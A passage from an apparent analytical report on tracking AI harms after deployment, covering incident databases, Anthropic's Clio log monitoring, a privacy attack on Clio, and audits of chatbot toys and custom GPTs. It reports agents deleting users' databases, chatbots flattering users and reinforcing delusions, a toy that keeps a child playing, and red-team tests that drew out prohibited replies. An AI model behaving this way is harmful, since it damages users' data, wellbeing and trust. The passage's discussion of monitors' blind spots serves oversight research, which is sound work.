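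| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| OECD cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
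| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm grew by an estimated 70% or so, and the estimated risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. The raw OECD count rose almost tenfold, so on these estimates it greatly overstates the growth in harm. The researchers' model allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

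The fall in risk is less well founded than it appears in the table. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's rate of undesired replies, so the improvement per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's own results. OpenAI had measured that rate on challenging conversations, but the researchers applied it to ordinary ones and to every other firm's chatbot. They acknowledge the problem with applying it to other firms, which matters because companion apps popular with teenagers may behave quite differently. The incident databases supplied only a minimum figure for harm, which was too low to affect the result much.

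Even that minimum depends on how an analyst reads the entries. The 12 matches from the AI Incident Database in 2025 yielded a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025, because two of them described widespread patterns rather than single events. The method also couldn't classify deliberate harms such as cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't report how often they try. Still, analysts who use the method have to state what they are counting and what they are dividing by, which they don't have to do when they cite the databases' own totals.

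### Harms that nobody else was collecting

Even if the counts are poor, defenders of the databases can argue that the entries reveal kinds of harm no official channel was collecting. One example is AI agents destroying their users' files. The incidents added between February and April 2026 include reports that a Claude Code agent deleted a website's production database and its snapshots, that Google's Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache, and that a Cursor agent deleted another firm's production database. Nobody was physically hurt, and no safety regulator routinely collects such cases. Together with the earlier Replit case, these reports suggest a hazard shared by several companies' agents when they have permission to delete data, though any one of them could be mistaken for a single customer's bad luck.

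A comparison with what developers write about their own models also supports the defence. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Pooja Rao, Sanja Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), extracted about 3,000 distinct mentions of risk from nearly 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face and compared them with risks that researchers had identified and with cases in the AI Incident Database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, and researchers on wider social effects. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common among the recorded incidents. Deepfake scams attract press coverage, so the comparison can't establish how common fraud is, but it does show that developers were leaving out a harm that was already happening.

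The databases can also show what happens after a failure. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, looking closely at cases with a recorded public response. Even when a responsible party could be identified, accountability did not necessarily follow. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on who had built the technology, who was harmed and how badly. Richards and colleagues accept that press reports contain too little technical detail for the database to do what aviation's accident records do. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* also studies responses, across 9,705 entries from three databases, but uses only the first article linked to each entry, so it probably misses many lawsuits and policy changes, which tend to come later.

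The defence is weaker for other kinds of harm. US road-safety regulators already collect reports of crashes involving automated driving, and police forces take complaints about fraud. In November 2026, a faked video of a Slovenian surgeon advertised a parasite remedy, and the country's medical chamber told the police and two regulators before the case entered the AI Incident Database. In a case like this, the editors' contribution is to group the video with similar ones from Croatia, Bulgaria and Albania, which no national authority has much reason to do.

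The record contains less about faults in base models than its size suggests. About half of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 belong to four groups dominated by faked images, voices and videos, and most of their titles name no model. Chatbot harms and agent failures, where the product is usually known, account for 22. According to McGregor, one reason companies don't fill the gap is that the catalogues of accidents they need to improve their products can also be used against them in product liability cases.

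The databases also depend on somebody noticing a harm. Only five of the 148 incidents concern jobs, prices or economic profiling. One of the five is an allegation that Eightfold AI's tools secretly scored job applicants, who would have had little chance of discovering it.

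## What model providers' usage logs show and miss

A model provider's logs can include conversations with people who got bad advice and never realised it. Public incident databases almost always miss these people. Whether the provider finds them depends on how it searches the logs and whether it kept their conversations.

### How a provider searches its traffic

Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automated checks. The first uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". These screen messages and replies while the user is waiting, so they have to be fast. Slower classifiers that use more computing then examine the conversations the first layer flagged. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the real-time checks cannot detect. For instance, a slightly wrong medicine dose could pass the first two layers,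 but a program that searches a month of logs might find the same wrong dose in hundreds of conversations.

Stored logs also help a provider catch people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it will miss the connection between the tasks. OpenAI similarly says, in a report quoted by Gizmodo, that it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions.

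Human reviewers read some of what the software flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. Even a good classifier would give such a group many wrongly flagged messages to read when what it looks for is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. If a classifier caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, then out of a million messages it would flag 90 of the 100 that showed such signs and about 1,000 that didn't, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

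Rarity also makes the true rate hard to estimate. The classifier in this example flags 0.109% of messages, about eleven times the real share. An analyst who knows its error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false alarm rate)

The correction works only if the analyst knows the false alarm rate very precisely. If that rate is really 0.11% and the analyst assumes 0.10%, the formula gives about 0.02%, twice the true figure. OpenAI warns that these conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are so rare.

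### How Clio groups conversations

Classifiers mostly find the harms they were built to find. Anthropic developed a system called Clio to look for patterns that nobody had specified in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. Clio extracts features, or "facets", from each conversation. It counts some directly, such as the number of turns. A language model writes others, such as a short description of what the user wanted, and has instructions to leave out private details. For the person asking about two medicines, the description might be "asks whether two drugs are safe together".
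2. Clio converts the descriptions into embeddings and sorts them with a method called k-means. This starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each description to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats the process until the groups settle.
3. Clio drops any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A language model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again leaving out private details. Another check removes groups whose summaries still contain any.
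5. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something much narrower.

The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries.

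The 94% result is good evidence that Clio can estimate what share of conversations are about medicine. The test measured only whether Clio identified the subject, so it doesn't show how often Clio would detect wrong medical answers.

Dropping small groups can also remove the cases a safety analyst wants. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million will contain about ten cases. With a minimum of 50, Clio would drop them even if it put all ten in one group. In practice, it would probably scatter them among thousands of ordinary medical questions. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events and can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

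For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one investigation, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but together they exposed a spam network, which Anthropic banned.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the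 researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, they could not have found mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and given outsiders limited access. In a 2026 pilot, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each ran a study on about 250,000 conversations. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and percentages. According to Anthropic, a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff reword their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to practise on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude.

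### What the companies have published

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates concern mental health, and the Australian Psychological Society converted them into numbers of people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers political use, and the Stanford group studied the work people delegate to Claude. None of these figures includes conversations in other firms' products.

| What was counted | Conversations or users covered | Result |
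|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.15%, about 1.2 million people |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.07%, about 560,000 people |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | Claude.ai, during one week in 2026 | About 0.002% of conversations |
| People delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo | Claude.ai consumer accounts, April–May 2026 | Over half of conversations |

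OpenAI's percentages measure how many users show signs of distress, regardless of whether the chatbot helped them or made things worse. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of delusional users' conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs, including dangerous ones. Because the analysis looked only at people who were already delusional, it can't show how often this happens among users in general. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced by 65% the share of replies in difficult mental health conversations that fell short of its standards. The company set those standards and measured compliance itself.

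The election figure of 0.002% amounts to only five of the 250,000 conversations Anthropic analysed. If this was a simple random sample, that count is consistent with any true rate between roughly 0.0006% and 0.005%. Violations were evidently rare on Claude.ai that week, but a later figure of 0.004% would be weak evidence that the rate had doubled.

Two of the pilot studies offer evidence on whether people keep their own judgement and how they feel while using Claude. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. But even people who gave Claude clear directions varied in how well they understood what it produced. According to Anthropic's summary, early results from Oxford link warmth from Claude with more positive feelings in users, and refusals or disagreement from Claude with pushback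 from users. These are correlations, so warm replies may make users feel more positive, or positive users may prompt warmer replies. The pilot excluded all data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it did not cover any downstream product that uses Claude through the API.

Reports on deliberate misuse cover business traffic better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fake dating apps to Russian espionage. In one case, criminals stole companies' API keys, the codes that give software access to a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have arrived under a legitimate customer's credentials. Some of Anthropic's logs recorded the harm as it happened, because the attackers had Claude run commands on their victims' computers.

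Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they don't show how common misuse is. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and staff investigations identified them. Better detection would increase that number even if attacks did not become more frequent.

Providers largely decide for themselves what to publish and how to count it. OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania are 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference that comes entirely from the choice of unit. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Tanjaya and Pratt collect more than 70 examples of how organisations document the effects of their models. They recommend sharing usage data (including information on downstream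 applications), research on social effects, information on incidents and policy violations, and user feedback. The obstacles they identify include missing standards and misaligned incentives. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge one incentive against sharing, which is that competitors can learn about a provider's customers from its usage data.

### Privacy objections

Many of the conversations most useful for finding harm are ones that people would least like a stranger to read. Clio's designers added several imperfect protections because they thought a private detail was unlikely to get past all of them. Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real conversations from WildChat. Their simulated attacker could add conversations to the data and read the published summaries. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom,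 the attacker recovered that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack's confident answers were almost always right, and Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks.

Anthropic questioned how practical the attack would be but acknowledged the general risk. It also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose testers could not identify any users in the data Anthropic shared with outside researchers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who knows a study's design and adds conversations to expose a particular person. They say this attack becomes more plausible as more outsiders get access. They also found that fewer conversations are vulnerable when the total is large. Anthropic's real traffic is much larger than their test data, so the 65% figure probably overstates the danger to any one Claude user today.

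Because the attack relies on detailed written summaries, it is a strong argument against publishing thousands of them but a much weaker one against publishing a number, such as the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. A provider could also use differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data will barely change the published result, though Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio's rich text descriptions. The same guarantee prevents the result from revealing a harm that happened to only one person, so an investigator looking for a single serious case would still need access to the original log.

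Safety investigations raise a separate privacy problem because authorised staff can identify accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic says on its help pages that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a particular person's behaviour, but that applies when the company is studying general patterns of use. Anthropic could not have confirmed and banned the spam network without reading conversations and identifying accounts, and investigators would need to do the same to find out what a chatbot told someone before an injury. People may become less open with a chatbot if they think an employee might read what they write, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a system like Clio could erode users' trust. Restricting access to a few trained reviewers and recording every search would reduce the risk of abuse, though users would still have to trust the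 company to follow these rules.

### Business data that providers don't keep

Business customers have been able to address their privacy objections by contract. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing them. The provider can still run real-time checks, but it cannot search the prompts and replies later.

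In June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its strongest models. Under its *Covered Models* rules, it keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days, even when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Settings for its other models did not change. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic reports that laws restrict who may see some customers' legal papers or drug-safety reports, and that businesses must notify their own customers when another company starts holding their data.

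In August, by contrast, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep the option and announced a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's related conversations, while the text stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys only the customer holds. If the checks find a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity but can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

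Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and review the alerts themselves. It planned to phase this in from autumn 2026. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible customers can again use the strongest generally available models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

These systems are a reasonable compromise for catching hackers but are less suited to detecting harm from ordinary use. Anthropic says its alerts cover serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and signs of stolen passwords or keys. A hospital assistant that recommends unsafe doses to honest users would not obviously trigger any of these alerts. If several hospitals noticed the problem, each would have its own evidence, and the provider might see none of it.

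Thirty days is also short compared with the time many harms take to surface. If a patient's family sues six months after an injury, the provider will normally have deleted the conversation, unless it had already opened a safety investigation or had a legal duty to keep it. The downstream firm's records may then be the only ones left.

### Harm outside the logs

Even when a provider keeps its API traffic, the logs may not identify a downstream product's users. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on some of Anthropic's API traffic for safety investigations but published none of the results, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's monitoring finds faults in products built on Claude. The decentralised use of open-weight models leaves their makers without logs. Tanjaya and Pratt list such use as one of five main challenges and call for research into ways of collecting information about it.

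Even a complete log usually ends with the conversation, so providers can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice much better than they can how many people that advice hurts.

Automated monitors also miss problems within the systems they watch. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in the AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Chen and colleagues note that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools built for other kinds of software.

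Most of these incidents were technical failures, not injuries. Of the severe incidents the researchers studied in detail, 49.8% involved poor performance and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output from the model, and users were often the ones who noticed it. Monitors can easily measure a slow reply, but a fluent wrong answer looks like a normal one, so they probably miss a larger share of harmful answers than of outages. The 38.3% also excludes incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed.

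### Watching agents through public registries

Outsiders can study how AI agents are used without providers' logs by counting the tools that developers publish for them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software such as email, databases and payment systems. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that take actions such as editing a file or sending money. Stein could estimate use from download records for about 42,000 of the tools.

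Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. An agent that can only read files may mislead its user, but one with action tools can also delete a database, as in the cases the AI Incident Database collected.

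This method covers agents built on any company's models, including open-weight ones, and doesn't require anyone to read private conversations. It can also reveal new kinds of tools early. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Stein tried the method with Britain's financial authorities to track the growth of tools that let agents make payments.

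Stein could not observe whether anyone used a tool after downloading it, a weakness that download counts also have for open-weight models. Tools that firms build privately never appear in the registries. A download also doesn't identify the base model behind the agent or show whether a payment went to the wrong person. A regulator who saw payment tools spreading quickly would know to ask banks about agents' mistakes, but would need the banks' transaction records and customers' complaints to find any.

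## Outside tests of products built on a base model

Anyone who can buy a product can test it without asking the downstream firm for its logs. Testers also see things that may be missing from a model provider's records, such as the age range on a toy's box or what the toy does when a child tries to stop playing.

### Testing a talking bear

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has reported on dangerous toys for four decades, bought four toys with built-in chatbots to test (Murray, Cross and colleagues, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, 2025). The group could test only three because the fourth, Robot MINI, couldn't hold an internet connection.

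The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They raised sensitive topics at the start of a conversation and again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys they wanted to leave. Experts in developmental psychology endorsed the approach, but no children took part.

| Toy | Model | Dangerous objects | Mature topics in longer conversations |
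|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, from Curio | Unclear; OpenAI and Perplexity may receive data | Said where to find plastic bags | Kept clear limits, refusing to discuss weapons |
| Miko 3 | Not disclosed | Said where to find plastic bags and matches | Forgot the conversation after a few prompts at most |
| Kumma, from FoloToy | GPT-4o, the default | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed many sexually explicit topics |
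| Kumma, changed setting | Mistral Large | Explained step by step how to light a match | No result given |

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear, tended to give a little information about a mature topic and then change the subject in short exchanges, but its safeguards failed in longer ones. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear described several sexual practices. In other conversations, it raised explicit ideas that the researcher had not introduced.

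OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which suggests that the model contributed to the failures. But Curio's privacy policy also lists OpenAI among the companies that handle children's data, and its toy's safeguards held up. A toymaker's own instructions and filters may therefore compensate for a weakness in the model. This comparison is limited because Curio doesn't disclose which model writes its toy's replies. Separating the two causes would have required holding the same conversations with GPT-4o outside the bear, and the researchers reported no such test.

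One of Miko 3's faults was easier to trace. The toy sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. Its screen showed the words it had heard, so the researchers could see that the error began in speech recognition, which would have passed the same wrong words to any language model.

Kumma's owners could choose its model through a web page, so its answers could come from different providers' models. Murray and colleagues quote match-lighting instructions that the bear gave while running Mistral Large, but the OECD monitor's entry attributes instructions on lighting matches to GPT-4o. An analyst who relied on that entry could blame the wrong provider for the answer that PIRG published.

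### Suspension and return to sale

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025). FoloToy first withdrew only Kumma, then paused sales of all its products, as Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports. It also announced an internal safety review.

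FoloToy's bear, Kumma, was back on sale within two weeks. On 24 November the company said it had begun restoring sales after "a full week of rigorous review", a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. Reports conflict on which model the bear used after its return. Some said FoloToy had moved to Coze, a chatbot platform from the Chinese company ByteDance, but Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the choices on Kumma's web page and concluded that OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy was apparently over.

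In December PIRG reported that the Kumma bear no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy had strengthened its safety software at about the same time as the available models changed, so the retest can't show which change helped.

PIRG had found the problem but could only publicise it. OpenAI could cut off every FoloToy product that used its models, and did so within a day, but it could not withdraw the bear from sale or stop the bear from running a competitor's model. FoloToy could do both and also rewrite the bear's instructions.

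The quick response came only after outsiders had tested Kumma, even though its product page advertised GPT-4o and OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitors its services for policy violations. OpenAI bars children under 13 from using its models directly but lets other firms build children's products on them, provided those firms "keep minors safe".

Suspending one developer also left similar products on sale. Amazon still offered several teddy bears advertised as running on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, called removing a single product "a good step but far from a systemic fix".

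PIRG followed up in March 2026 with a report on how AI companies supervise the developers who pay for their models. Landymore writes in *Model Behavior* that the report suggested leading companies do little to police how these developers use the models. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading AI models. An advertisement doesn't prove which model a toy uses, so a provider would have to match each toy to a customer account before it could act.

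Murray and colleagues found that none of the toymakers they tested were open enough about their models and safeguards. Getting that information has taken political pressure. Two US senators asked six companies, including FoloToy, what safeguards they had. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter asking the companies to publish their answers.

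### Comparing products with the model underneath

A much larger audit included the comparison that the toy tests lacked. It covered custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people make by giving one of OpenAI's models instructions, files or connections to other services, and can publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. The model's parameters do not change, and outsiders can't read the added instructions.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 custom GPTs against three OpenAI rules. The rules prohibited academic dishonesty, violations of other people's privacy, and GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship. To find GPTs that might break each rule, the researchers searched the GPT Store for words such as "homework", "hacking" and "girlfriend".

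For each GPT, GPT-4o read the title and description and wrote five direct requests that might lead to a violation. One was for instructions on building a tool to monitor someone's online activity without consent. A program entered the requests through the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o then judged the replies against the researchers' more detailed versions of the rules. A GPT failed if it gave even one prohibited reply.

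By this standard, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The overall rate can't be applied to the whole store, because a search for "girlfriend" finds products designed to do what the romance rule prohibits.

The automated judge also made errors. It was right about 97.5% of the time on 40 exchanges that a researcher had labelled. If it wrongly rejected 2.5% of acceptable replies, a GPT that gave five acceptable replies would have a 12% chance of failing (1 − 0.975^5). The low failure rate among cybersecurity GPTs suggests that the judge wrongly rejected a smaller share than that, at least on cybersecurity.

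The researchers then put the same requests to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They managed to repeat the test for 688 of the GPTs. The results for GPT-4 were:

| | ChatGPT with GPT-4 failed | ChatGPT with GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Custom GPT failed** | 348 | 34 |
| **Custom GPT passed** | 14 | 292 |

The verdicts on the custom GPTs and on GPT-4 matched in 93% of cases, and the results for GPT-4o were almost identical. Of the 382 custom GPTs that failed, 348 had failures that GPT-4 reproduced without the customisation. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations originate in the base model, and that customisation tends to amplify them. The 48 mismatches support the conclusion about amplification. In 34, only the custom GPT failed, and in the other 14, only GPT-4 did. If customisation made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

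The maker of one academic GPT advertised it as a tool for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked. The GPT inherited this ability from GPT-4, so its maker need not have intended it.

"Originates in the base model" is too strong for some of the other failures, however. OpenAI's romance rule applies to GPTs dedicated to companionship, so ChatGPT doesn't break it by writing one affectionate reply on request, even if the judge marks that reply as a failure. The pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't record how severe a failure is. Several romantic GPTs adopted the persona of a partner or linked to outside services advertising similar chatbots, which the base models did not do in response to comparable requests.

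The baseline was ChatGPT, which has standing instructions of its own, so it was not a completely bare model. The results apply only to products that add instructions, files and tools. A firm that trains the model further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, could introduce many more faults.

Despite these limits, a provider can use the comparison to decide where to address the behaviour. Removing the 348 GPTs one at a time would leave the behaviour available to the next person to build on the same model, whereas changing the model could affect all 348. For the other 34, the provider would do better to start with each GPT's own instructions and files.

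### Reporting a flaw to every firm that may have it

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later OpenAI expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately, which was impractical for so many. After another two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared from the store. By contrast, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access a day after PIRG's report. Two cases are too few to establish what makes a provider act, but testers with hundreds of findings evidently needed a better way to report them.

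*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposes a process for reporting flaws in AI systems. It adapts practices from computer security, where researchers commonly report a software flaw to the company responsible before publishing the details. The process begins with a standard report that describes the flaw and the system in which it occurred. A useful report on Kumma would include the date and the model selected, and would keep the answers from GPT-4o and Mistral Large separate. It would also include the full conversation, because the worst failures appeared only after many exchanges.

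Testers would need legal protection too. A provider's terms may prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards, so even someone testing in good faith risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked AI companies to protect good-faith research from both. Losing an account can end a study. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, had to test custom GPTs through logged-in sessions on the ChatGPT website because OpenAI provides no API for them.

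A model provider's promise not to sue testers may not protect someone who tests another company's product built on that model. OpenAI could promise not to sue people who test GPT-4o, but that wouldn't bind a toymaker whose own terms prohibit tampering with its device. Companies would reasonably want such promises to exclude testers who steal customers' data or disrupt a service.

The last part of the proposal is a coordinator that passes a report to every provider the flaw may affect. After the Kumma tests, a coordinator could have sent the match-lighting answer to Mistral and warned other toymakers using GPT-4o about long conversations. But it would have had to identify those toymakers, and there is no complete public list of the products built on each model.

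Sending a report to many firms also makes it more likely to leak before they have fixed the problem. A leak would matter a great deal if the report contained a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon. It would matter less if the report described a toy bear that fails after an hour of ordinary conversation, because parents have good reason to want that information at once.

Companies and governments have adopted parts of this. For example, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers access for outside evaluators. But that access doesn't ensure that when a flaw is found in one product, the makers of other products learn about it.

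OpenAI's store also shows that a firm can have a reporting rule without checking compliance. OpenAI requires custom GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, but *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found working links for only 92 of 109 service domains. The study also found that OpenAI did not enforce any review of the policies' contents.

### From a failed test to actual harm

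The number of people a fault hurts depends on how often users do something that can trigger it, how often the product then fails, and how often the failure causes harm. Outside tests mainly measure how often the product fails once a tester has tried to trigger the fault. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask about kink the way their researchers did. They also describe the published replies as only a sample, because the toys sometimes answered the same question differently.

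If a toy failed in nine out of ten long conversations about sex, but only one child in 10,000 ever started one, fewer than one child in 10,000 would encounter the failure. A milder fault could affect far more children. When a researcher told Miko 3, "I want to play with my friends," it sometimes started a nursery-rhyme video instead of saying goodbye. Every child eventually stops playing, so many could encounter this behaviour. The test can't show whether it makes them play longer or see less of their friends.

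For its audit *AI Toys* (2026), the US non-profit Common Sense Media tested three companion toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. Because the testers chose the questions, this figure does not measure how often children hear inappropriate replies in ordinary use.

Many children could still be exposed to such toys. In a survey of 1,004 parents of children aged up to 8, 49% had bought or were considering buying one, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). That figure combines buyers with parents who were only considering it, so it doesn't show how many children use the toys.

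A product can also pass a test and still be unsafe. A custom GPT that breaks the rules on 45% of relevant requests has about a 5% chance of passing all five test requests. Kumma usually tried to change the subject when researchers raised mature topics early in a conversation, so a test of single questions could have missed its most explicit replies. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that GPTs that passed their test may behave unsafely in longer conversations, and they treat the failure rates they measured as a lower bound.

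Results also go out of date. FoloToy put a changed bear on sale 11 days after PIRG published its findings, so parents reading the original report in December could not assume it described the toy in the shop. Automated audits are cheap enough to repeat often. The one covering 782 custom GPTs cost $10.06 in model fees, just over a cent per GPT. Hour-long conversations with a physical toy take much more work, but testers would have to repeat those too after the model changed.

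Curio has some evidence that outside testers lack, because it keeps transcripts of children's conversations for up to 90 days so that parents can monitor them. With suitable privacy protections, the company could count how often children raise the topics PIRG tested and check how its toys reply. Like a provider's logs, though, the transcripts would rarely show whether a reply led to an injury.

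## Complaints, surveys and court cases

A toymaker's transcript ends when the conversation does, but the person who was hurt, or a relative, often knows what happened next. These people already write to companies, regulators and lawyers, mostly separately, so each complaint can look like an isolated case.

### Aggregated individual reporting

In late April 2025, ChatGPT users complained online that an update to GPT-4o had made the chatbot agree with conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think luck played a part in this quick response. The chatbot's flattery seemed to affect everybody and made funny screenshots, so complaints spread quickly on Twitter, where likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many users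 agreed. At around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Their accounts reached national magazines as individual stories, but OpenAI did not act as quickly on them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was probably also harder to fix.

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting as a way to collect such accounts deliberately. People affected by one AI system report specific experiences that they believe harmed them. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and acts on certain findings. They give four examples, only the first of which is an established public reporting system.

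| System | Who collects reports | What a person submits | Finding that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in the United States | Government health agencies | The vaccine, the reaction and demographic details | Reports of a reaction exceed its normal frequency | Research into that reaction; public notice |
| One bank's loan algorithm (hypothetical) | A non-profit | Demographic details and a claim of discrimination | One group suffers a disproportionate rate of harm | Gathering evidence for a legal case |
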